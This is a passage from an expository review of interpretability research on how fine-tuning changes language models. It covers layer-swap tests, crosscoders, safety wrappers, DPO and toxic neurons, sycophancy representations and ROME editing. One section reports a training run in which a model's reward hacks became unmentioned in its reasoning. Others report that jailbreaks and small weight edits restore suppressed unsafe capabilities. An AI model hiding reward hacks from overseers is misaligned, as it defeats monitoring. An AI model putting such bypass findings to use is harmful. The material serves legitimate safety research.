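Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures this joint effect for whole blocks of layers. The test splits a base model B and its trained descendant D at the same layer. U_B and U_D are the states that their early layers produce, and L_B and L_D are their late layers. Running each state through each set of late layers gives four combinations. For each one, Zhou computes

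Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For released models, t⁺ is the token that the trained model prefers and t⁻ the one that the base model prefers, at the first position where they disagree. The effect of replacing the late layers is then

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) on the base model's early state
Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) on the trained model's early state

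and the interaction is

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

In the small network, w₁ is the early part, w₂ is the late part, and y replaces the logit difference. Δ_B is then 2 − 1 = 1, Δ_D is 4 − 2 = 2, and C is 1, which is the third of the change that neither weight produces alone.

OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the preference for its own token by 3.430 logits when given the base model's early state and by 3.275 when given its own. The interaction, 3.275 − 3.430, is about −0.15 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the late layers had a large learned effect that didn't depend on how training had changed the early layers.

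Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the late layers added 0.759 logits on the base state and 2.439 on the trained state, so less than a third of their effect remained without the trained early layers. A researcher who measured only the effect on the trained state would miss this dependence. The interaction also depends on the prompts. On a general set of 1,400 prompts, it was −0.535 for OpenMath2, and this time the difference from zero was statistically clear. For the other six released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction ranged from 0.458 to 2.202.

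The test separates the edit to h from the edit to y in the first section's two-equation example if the boundary is between h and y. At x = 3, the edit to y lowers the output by 6 whichever network supplies h, so Δ_B and Δ_D are both −6. After the edit to h, the late equation is the same in both networks, so Δ_B and Δ_D are both 0 and the whole change comes from upstream. For latent capabilities, the most useful combination is the trained model's early state with the base model's late layers. If this hybrid gives the old answer, enough of the early computation remains for the base model's late layers to produce it.

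C is Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B). A positive value means that the combined effect of the early and late changes on Y is greater than the sum of their separate effects. C alone doesn't show which half depends on the other, because it stays the same if early and late swap roles.

### The same responses, learned in different ways

Released models differ in their data, training methods and history, so comparing them can't show what makes the interaction large or small. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed only in how the form of the answer was specified. Each model learned to answer in four forms: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One model in each pair was trained with ordinary instructions for the form, and the other with meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Both had the same problems, target responses and number of updates. Both were also trained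 with LoRA, which learns a small correction to each selected weight matrix and leaves the original weights fixed.

Both versions used the requested form on at least 99.8% of new problems, and their weight changes were closely matched in size. Yet the interaction was higher in the models that learned codes than in those that learned ordinary instructions, by a pooled 5.56 logits for models built on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for those built on Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in all six pairs of training runs, by 2.09 to 9.50 logits. So neither the responses a model learns nor the size of its weight change determines how its early and late layers combine to produce those responses.

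Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already encode the meaning of an ordinary request for JSON, so the late layers can act on that existing state, whereas a new code needs early layers trained to encode its meaning. This is plausible, but the Llama results complicate it. All three Llama models trained on ordinary instructions had strongly negative interactions, between −3.8 and −6.2, and so did two of the three trained on codes, at about −2.5. A negative interaction can arise when the early and late changes do overlapping work, so that each adds less once the other is in place. Training on codes made the interaction less negative in those two models, but their late layers still had a larger effect when acting on the base model's early state than on their own model's early state.

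### Looking for new concepts

All of these methods require a researcher to choose which parts to swap. A crosscoder instead searches for concepts that differ between two models. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on the activations of both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write its reconstruction of each model's activations as

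base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant
chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j on a given text, and it is the same for both models. Each model has its own direction dⱼ for the feature. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero and the chat model's does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning created it.

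This inference often fails because of the penalty that the original crosscoders use to keep most features inactive, fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖), where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, dropping its base direction may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. Suppose the concept has activity 1 and a direction of length 2 in each model. One shared feature adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active at the same time also add 2 + 2 = 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had deleted one concept and created another.

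To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues multiply a supposedly chat-only feature by whatever factor best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original type of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most showed one or both errors.

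A different training rule, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features across each batch of texts. Using two features for one concept takes up two of these places, so training favours a single shared feature. This largely removed the errors. The remaining chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal. Minder and colleagues also found that these features could reduce the gap between the base and chat models' predictions. This provides causal evidence, which the crosscoder's labels alone do not.

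The table sets out which question each method can answer.

| Method | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying activations | Copy trained activations into the base model | Copy base activations into the trained model | Where the difference takes effect, which may be downstream of the changed weights |
| Weight patching | Copy trained weights into the base model | Put base weights back into the trained model | Which changed weights contribute, at the scale of the parts copied |
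| Four-cell test | Δ_B, for the late layers | Δ_D, for the late layers | Only before or after the chosen boundary |
| Crosscoder | Needs a separate intervention | Needs a separate intervention | Which concepts differ at the layer studied |

### When an intervention misleads

A swap can put a network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name, Mary. When random noise was added to the representation of the second "John", these heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. When that "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads kept their usual pattern, with the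 names' roles reversed. The two methods also identified different heads as important. In tests of factual recall, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

Comparisons between models can use the same prompt for both, which avoids noise, but the base model receives activations or weights that it never trained with. In the entity-tracking experiments, the two models' activations were compatible enough that copying them improved performance. Zhou checked for one kind of mismatch by fitting a rotation between the models' activations on half of the prompts. On the other half, the average interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a simple rotation doesn't explain the result. The hybrid models are still artificial, though, and the test only measures preferences between two tokens, so it doesn't show how a hybrid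 would behave over a whole conversation.

The choice of metric can hide an effect or exaggerate it. GPT-2 small has an attention head that pushes the model away from the right name. In the patched experiment, the probability of that name started at 0.03, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03, and its effect did not reach Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection. They did detect the head when they measured the difference between two logits, which has no such floor, and they recommend this metric for most purposes.

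However, a logit difference depends on the comparison token. In the experiment with codes, Zhou first chose this token separately for each version, then switched to a shared one before pooling the results because the two versions' tokens almost never matched. Measuring the target token's logit alone leaves the Llama result almost unchanged at 4.13 but cuts the Qwen result from 5.56 to 2.15. The 95% interval for the lower Qwen figure starts at 0.06, so the direction of the Qwen result is better supported than its size.

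Tests of necessity are less reliable when later layers compensate for a removed component, which is called the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output when everything else stays fixed, from its total effect, which includes how later layers respond. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. A layer that directly contributed 10 logits would seem to contribute only 3. Part of the recovery came from MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and lowered it less after the replacement. If fine-tuning strengthened this compensation, removing the original component would do less damage than before, even if that component still worked the same way.

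### When the intervention fails

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched successive Olmo 3 checkpoints for the mechanism that carries digits in addition, but could not control it. Simple classifiers predicted the carry from activations at the end of the prompt with 71% accuracy for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and 74% for the final one, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the classifier's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Distributed alignment search, which learned to swap about half of the dimensions at one layer, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of test cases for the earlier checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Copying activations directly never produced it.

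Dalton also crossed the early layers of one checkpoint with the late layers of the other and found interactions close to zero. This is much weaker evidence than the similar OpenMath2 result. OpenMath2's late layers had an effect of more than 3 logits, and the test showed that this effect did not depend on the early layers. In Dalton's experiment, copying the opposite carry had only a slight effect on one digit and almost none on the whole answer, so there was little effect to test for dependence on the early layers. The carry may be spread over many positions, the intervention may have been in the wrong place, or the model may not add the way people do on paper. The results don't show which explanation is right, and they are not evidence that later training left the mechanism unchanged.

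Swapping the models' written reasoning had a clearer effect. On 100 problems, the earlier checkpoint got 89% right after reading its own worked solutions and 96% after reading the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint got 91% after reading the earlier checkpoint's solutions and 95% after reading its own. So part of what later training changed was the text that the model wrote and then read back, which researchers could easily miss if they looked for a new carry mechanism in its activations. Both checkpoints got 98% or more with no written solution, so on these easy sums the final checkpoint's advantage was that its working led to fewer mistakes.

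## Does safety fine-tuning remove a capability or control its use?

Researchers can't show that fine-tuning removed a capability unless they know the model had it, and nobody has a complete list of a large language model's capabilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore worked mostly with small models whose capabilities they had built in or trained themselves. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's existing capabilities. In their experiments, it usually added a wrapper, a small learned transformation of a capability's output.

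### What it means to have a capability

Jain and colleagues divide an input x into a part that says which task to perform and a part x_d that holds the data. If the task is to count the a's in "abacab", x_d is the string "abacab". A capability C is a function f_C from data to answers, here from strings to numbers. A model M possesses C if, for every input that asks for it, a linear readout at some layer l gives the right answer:

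Readₗ(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Since l can be any layer, a model may have a capability that never shows in its answers. The definition also ties C to a range of inputs, much as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. The definition is generous, because a readout can find information that the rest of the model cannot use. The experiments therefore also check whether the model can be made to use the capability again.

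Whether an old capability survives depends partly on how useful it is for the new task. Suppose fine-tuning on a small dataset can turn f_C, the function for capability C, into g(f_C), where g is the wrapper, and the result is right on every fine-tuning example. C is strongly relevant to the task if the result is also right on all the other inputs those examples represent, and weakly relevant if it is right only on the examples. For a model that has to continue a film review beginning "The movie was definitely not bad", recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because "not" and "bad" often signal a hostile review but don't here.

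### Counting letters

The simplest experiment uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. The program counts the a's in a string, and fine-tuning then trains the model to count b's. In one version, every fine-tuning string has q more b's than a's. If q is 1, the model can answer every training question by counting the a's and adding 1, where "add 1" is a wrapper on the old capability. This method gives 5 for any string with four a's, which is right if the string has five b's but wrong if it has two.

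Compiled weights may not behave like trained ones, so Jain and colleagues also trained a small transformer on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by expanding symbols at random. Tokens at the start of each string specified the task and the letter. They first trained the model to count several letters, among other tasks, and then fine-tuned it only to count b's. They varied how often the initial training involved counting b's (0.1%, 10% or 30% of the time) and the share of fine-tuning strings in which "b" appeared exactly once more than "a" (0, 50, 80 or 100%). They also fine-tuned at two learning rates, a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in the initial training.

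Models with little earlier training on b's did well only on test strings that fitted the one-more-b pattern. Models with more of this training also did well on other strings, if some fine-tuning strings had broken the pattern. Accuracy on the old task of counting a's fell fastest when the model had little earlier training on b's and the pattern was strong. Anyone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the ability to count a's.

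Tests of the models' internals suggested otherwise. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the model worse at counting b's. The researchers chose neurons whose removal helped with the old task, so some improvement is unsurprising. But deleting neurons is very unlikely to teach a model to count, so a near-complete recovery means that most of the old computation was still there. Linear readouts could also usually recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. Their accuracy dropped only when the higher learning rate was combined with little earlier training on b's.

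The researchers then retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. This is a recovery test, which measures how little further training or internal change restores a suppressed behaviour. Models with plenty of earlier practice on b's began to count a's well again within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's and then learned to count a's by fine-tuning took 4,500 iterations and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

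Slow recovery isn't good evidence that a capability has gone. The reduction in iterations was fairly modest, at one third, even though deleting a few neurons was enough to restore the old ability in the same setting. Gradient descent can therefore take thousands of steps to undo something that a very small change to the network could undo at once.

### When wrappers form

The compiled model's attention patterns showed that both the learning rate and the relevance of the old capability affected the result. At the lower learning rate, the model kept attending to a's even though its task was now to count b's. At the higher rate, it changed its attention when the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut from a's to b's, but kept using the old computation when a shortcut was available.

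Safety training probably often meets these conditions. Developers usually fine-tune at low learning rates. A model can also fit a dataset of harmful requests and refusals by detecting the requests and changing its response, without changing its stored information about topics such as explosives. Jain and colleagues infer that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

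They tested the idea on somewhat more realistic models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These models had learned to include particular features on request, such as a plot twist. The researchers tried to train out the twists by filtering the data, alone or with one of two further changes, and then trained the models to write twists again. The table gives the share of stories with a twist during this retraining, for models that had lost the twists at the higher learning rate. A classifier based on GPT-3.5 judged whether each story had a twist.

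| How the model lost its twists | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left twists in almost half of the stories, so its fast recovery is weak evidence. The randomised version is a fairer test, because it started level with the model that had never trained on twists and then overtook it. Nearly every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from 16 stories. With so few stories, a figure could easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the comparison models never reached.

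### How DPO avoids toxic neurons

These experiments used supervised training on small models, mostly with artificial tasks. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied preference training on ordinary English in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Their model, GPT-2 medium, has 24 layers and was already several years old.

Each neuron in one of its MLP blocks has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream x when it does. The block's output is

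Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where φ is the nonlinear function. Lee and colleagues trained a linear readout to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy, and then searched for value vectors that pointed in the same direction. Several of them raised the scores of insults and swear words. On prompts chosen to provoke the model, its continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a single one of these vectors from the last layer brought the score down to 0.305.

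The researchers then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. Every set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its earlier version. The main difference was in the input to the toxic neurons. Provocative prompts had previously moved the residual stream into regions where these neurons fired, but after DPO a fairly consistent shift kept it out of those regions.

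Many small changes in earlier layers produced this shift. Most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the direction opposite to the shift. But most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron's activation is usually slightly negative rather than zero. A negative activation reverses the value vector it multiplies, so these small changes added up to a push away from the toxic regions. In causal terms, DPO left the toxic neurons' own equations almost unchanged and altered the equations that supply their input.

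Lee and colleagues tried to undo the alignment by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level, with no loss of fluency. They explain that the change enlarges the regions that trigger toxic output. In the formula above, however, multiplying kᵢ by 10 does not change where x · kᵢ is positive; it makes the neuron fire at least ten times as strongly where it already fires. The same change might well have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. Although the edit does not reverse what DPO did, it shows that the toxic value vectors still work and that a small change can bring their effect back, which is enough to call the capability latent.

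Wrappers like those in the counting models sit in a few neurons, mostly in the later half of the network. DPO's shift came from many neurons in earlier layers, so deleting a handful of them would probably not have exposed it. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the part of the DPO objective that keeps the model close to its reference copy, because that part favours many small changes over a few large ones. They did not test this by training without that part.

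### Telling safe requests from unsafe ones

Refusing dangerous instructions, unlike avoiding swear words, requires a model to understand the request, because the same words can be harmless in one request and dangerous in another. To study this, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used an artificial language in which each request combines a task with the thing to perform it on. For example, designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small transformers to follow such requests, then compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning objective as ways to make the models answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" token. They also ran similar tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and their chat versions.

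For each layer they computed the average activations for safe requests, μ_S, and for unsafe ones, μ_U. A request with activations a then gets the score

‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

which is positive if a is closer to the safe average. Safety fine-tuning pushed the two groups apart, especially in deeper layers. In the artificial language, DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised fine-tuning did.

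The change ΔW in the MLP weights had a large effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that the old weights W could not produce. A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why this matters. Let

W(a₁, a₂) = (a₁, 0)
ΔW(a₁, a₂) = (0, a₂)

and suppose that a₂ is 0 for safe requests and 1 for unsafe ones. With a₁ = 5, the old layer outputs (5, 0) for both. After training, the layer outputs (5, 0) for the safe request and (5, 1) for the unsafe one. Later layers can use the 1 as a signal to refuse, but the 5 that the old layer computed is still there. Real weight changes are less tidy, yet to the extent that they follow this pattern, they add a label to the old computation and do not cancel it.

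After safety fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance in activations for unsafe requests, while the leading direction for safe requests accounted for 12%. The artificial language may exaggerate this concentration, since a model can give the same answer to every unsafe request without keeping their activations distinct. Other studies have also found that refusal depends on a low-dimensional signal inside the model.

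Jain and colleagues tested the role of ΔW by replacing W with W + αΔW and varying α, where α = 0 gives the original layer and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Raising α made the groups more distinct, and values above 1 made the supervised fine-tuned model harder to attack without hurting performance on safe requests. This is stronger evidence than the clustering alone because it shows that the weight change helps control the behaviour.

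The attacks show that the capability survived, since a model that had lost it could not have performed the unsafe task. When a jailbreak succeeded, the activations it produced resembled those of a safe request, so ΔW had little effect on them and the model carried out the unsafe task. Against one model trained with DPO, an attack that blended safe and unsafe text succeeded 97.2% of the time, and one that paired a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 31.5%.

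The Llama chat models differ from their base versions in instruction tuning as well as safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of safety training. The comparison does show that the clustering also appears in models of a realistic size.

### Rewriting or reweighting

All three studies found that capabilities mostly survived, but they disagreed about the form of the change that suppressed them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, offer a way to separate the possibilities. They approximate the probability that a model shows some behaviour as

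p = σ( β · [z + τ] ), with z = Uᵀφ

φ is a standardised list of internal activations. U is a small set of directions along which the behaviour varies, which the paper calls the behaviour's chart, and z is the position of the model's current state along those directions. β sets how strongly that position affects the output, τ sets the threshold, and σ is the logistic function.

Training can therefore reduce a behaviour in three ways. It can move the chart U, so that different activations represent the behaviour, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting. It can change what they call occupancy, which is how often the model's states enter the part of the chart where the behaviour occurs. Or it can change the readout, meaning β and τ. They call both of these last two changes reweighting.

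For example, let the state be two numbers, (3, 0), and let U pick out the first, with β = 1 and τ = −1. The probability is then σ(3 − 1) = 0.88. Each change in the table lowers it to 0.27.

| What training changed | New probability | After setting the first number to 3 | After setting the second number to 3 | After restoring τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart: U now picks out the second number | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
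| Occupancy: the state is now (0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Readout: τ is now −4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

As in the earlier two-equation example, the outputs alone cannot separate these cases, but a different intervention restores the behaviour in each row.

Wang and colleagues applied this to repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and to sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. For each behaviour, they trained a sparse classifier to select the MLP neurons that best predicted it, then found the main directions of variation among those neurons. Across 23 models from four families, the method needed only 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy.

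They measured how active each neuron was and how much it contributed to its block's output. If a neuron adds the vector u to a block whose total output is m, its contribution is approximately (u · m)/‖m‖². With m = (4, 0) and u = (1, 2), this is 4/16, so the neuron supplies a quarter of the update. Both measures are useful because a neuron can be active whenever a behaviour occurs and still do little to cause it. Strengthening the selected neurons, or the directions they define, increased repetition in every model tested, so these neurons influence the behaviour as well as predict it.

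### What SFT and DPO did to Llama

Wang and colleagues ran their own training on Llama-3.1-8B to avoid the confounding differences between released models. They kept the starting model, the method of building the data and the test examples the same across runs. They used SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO, and trained the model both to increase and to decrease each behaviour.

They compared the trained model's chart with the base model's by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. This overlap is 1 if the charts are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a chart with a single direction, a turn of 30 degrees gives 0.75. They also measured how well the base model's chart still separated states with the behaviour from states without it, relative to the trained model's own chart. This ratio, which they call retention, is close to 1 if the base model's chart separates the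 states about as well as the trained model's. The last column of the table gives the two behaviour scores they report for each run.

| Behaviour | Method | Trained | Overlap | Retention | Behaviour scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | up | 0.693 | 0.938 | 0.968 and 0.723 |
| Repetition | SFT | down | 0.711 | 0.942 | 0.920 and 0.372 |
| Repetition | DPO | up | 0.960 | 1.096 | 0.918 and 0.403 |
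| Repetition | DPO | down | 0.920 | 1.049 | 0.885 and 0.434 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | up | 0.773 | 0.966 | 0.886 and 0.646 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | down | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.442 and 0.330 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | up | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.370 and 0.474 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | down | 0.939 | 0.995 | 0.342 and 0.436 |

The average overlap was 0.745 for SFT and 0.939 for DPO. The gap appeared in all four pairs of runs, opening early in training and persisting. Running DPO after SFT, as developers often do, did not restore the original representation. Overlap in those runs ended between 0.598 and 0.721, no higher than after SFT alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's representation, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the one it inherited.

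DPO may have preserved the charts better partly because it changed the behaviours less than SFT did. After training sycophancy up and down, the SFT runs finished at 0.886 and 0.442 on the first score, while the DPO runs finished at 0.370 and 0.342. For repetition, DPO's second score was slightly higher after training down than after training up. A better comparison would match SFT and DPO checkpoints that had changed a behaviour by the same amount.

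The second half of the conclusion is also less secure than the first. A stable chart shows that DPO did little rewriting, but not whether occupancy or readout changed instead. When Wang and colleagues measured these, the results varied with the behaviour, the type of chart and the estimation method, and they say the endpoints alone are not enough to determine which of the two is responsible.

### Does rewriting contradict the wrapper account?

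The two accounts seem to conflict. The counting experiments used supervised fine-tuning and found old capabilities mostly intact, whereas in the Llama runs supervised fine-tuning was the method that moved the representation. But a capability can move without disappearing. Suppose training rotates a layer's activations, so that φ becomes Rφ. Any readout w that worked before has an exact replacement, Rw, because

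(Rw) · (Rφ) = w · φ

Under Jain and colleagues' definition, the capability survives every rotation, even one that reduces the overlap to 0. A low overlap shows that the information has moved, and a researcher would need a new readout to find out whether any of it has been lost.

The retention figures suggest that the base model's chart still captured most of the behaviour after SFT, even though SFT rotated the charts by about 25 degrees on average. In three of the four SFT runs, the base model's chart separated the behaviour at least 93% as well as the trained model's own chart. In the fourth, which trained the model to be less sycophantic, the figure was 81%.

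The Llama results do limit the claim that fine-tuning makes only small, local changes. If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, the representation beneath it would not move, and tools built on the base model, such as a readout that monitors for sycophancy, would keep working. After SFT, these tools might need retraining. The counting experiments had already hinted at this limit, since readouts lost accuracy when the learning rate was higher and the capability was only weakly relevant to the fine-tuning task.

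The toxicity study fits the new framework well. DPO left the toxic neurons in place and kept the model's states away from them, which is a change in occupancy. The study of safe and unsafe requests is harder to place. DPO separated the two kinds of request more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, but that does not necessarily make it the more drastic method. A model can learn a strong new signal for refusal while its representation of the unsafe task does not move, and overlap between charts for a single behaviour would not reflect the new signal. Neither repetition nor sycophancy involves refusing a request, so the same contrast between SFT and DPO may not hold for refusals.

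A recovery test on the Llama runs would help show whether SFT removed sycophancy. If the models that SFT had made less sycophantic became sycophantic again after a few training steps, SFT would only have relocated the behaviour. If they needed about as much training as a model that had never been sycophantic, rewriting would come close to removal. Such a comparison model would be hard to obtain because ordinary text is full of people agreeing with each other.

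### When only the behaviour is visible

Outsiders usually have only behavioural evidence about the largest models. One example is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without properly doing the task.

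During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

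The model used 61% fewer hacking words, but the number of hacks it mentioned fell by much less. If the 26% rise means that there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, then the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, and mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth.

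These numbers show that training changed what the model wrote but did not make it hack less. They do not show how training changed the writing, because three different mechanisms would produce the same rise in silent hacks. The model may still have represented its plan as a shortcut while training weakened the link between that representation and its words, which would be a wrapper on reporting. Training may have moved the representation. Or the model may have started to reach the same shortcuts by a route that no longer passed through a state it would have described as cheating.

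Someone with the checkpoints could begin to separate these explanations by training a readout on the early, openly discussed hacks and applying it to the later silent ones. If the readout still detected the hacks, the old representation would have survived in roughly the same place, and the experimenter could strengthen it to see whether the model began mentioning its shortcuts again. If the readout failed, a new one trained on the silent hacks might show that the representation had moved. If that also failed, the third explanation would be more likely but not proven, because the information could be present in a form that a linear readout cannot detect.

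## Does knowledge editing replace a fact or cover it?

Knowledge editing is a cleaner test than safety training of whether old knowledge remains in a model, because the experimenter picks a single fact and knows both the old answer and the new one. Most of the research builds on two experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there with an editing method called ROME.

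### Tracing a fact

Their search method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a noisy prompt. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise in the vectors for "Space Needle" usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its clean value. With o for the right answer,

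total effect = P(o, clean) − P(o, corrupted)
indirect effect of a state = P(o, restored) − P(o, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP blocks at their corrupted values, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped. Freezing attention had no similar effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

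### The ROME edit

The last matrix W in an MLP block turns an input k into an output Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject, and Wk as a value that holds the model's information about that subject.

1. The experimenters run the model on texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening, and average the inputs to W at the last token of the name. This gives the key k\*.
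2. Gradient descent finds an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties.
3. A formula gives the matrix Ŵ that sends k\* to v\* and otherwise disturbs the layer's responses as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

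C summarises the directions in which ordinary keys point and is estimated from Wikipedia text. Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the layer's current output. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

In a two-dimensional case, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The current output Wk\* is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change to W has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

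| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit does not affect the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key. The key (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with the edited key, so it receives 80% of the change, even if it belongs to an unrelated subject.

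AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, reduces this problem by confining the change to directions orthogonal to the keys of protected facts. To protect (0.8, 0.6) in the example, every row of the change must be a multiple of (0.6, −0.8). The edited matrix then has rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). It still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and now leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, but it sends (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33). Two dimensions are too few to protect both keys while making the edit, but the matrices in language models have thousands of dimensions.

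Meng and colleagues tested ROME on Counterfact. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was just as successful on the edited prompts, but it reduced the preference for the true answer on similar subjects to 40.4%.

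The edits also carried over into longer text. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text about his work with a fellow physician, and its account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when prompted for Seattle's famous landmark, which needs a separate edit.

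### Where a fact acts and where to change it

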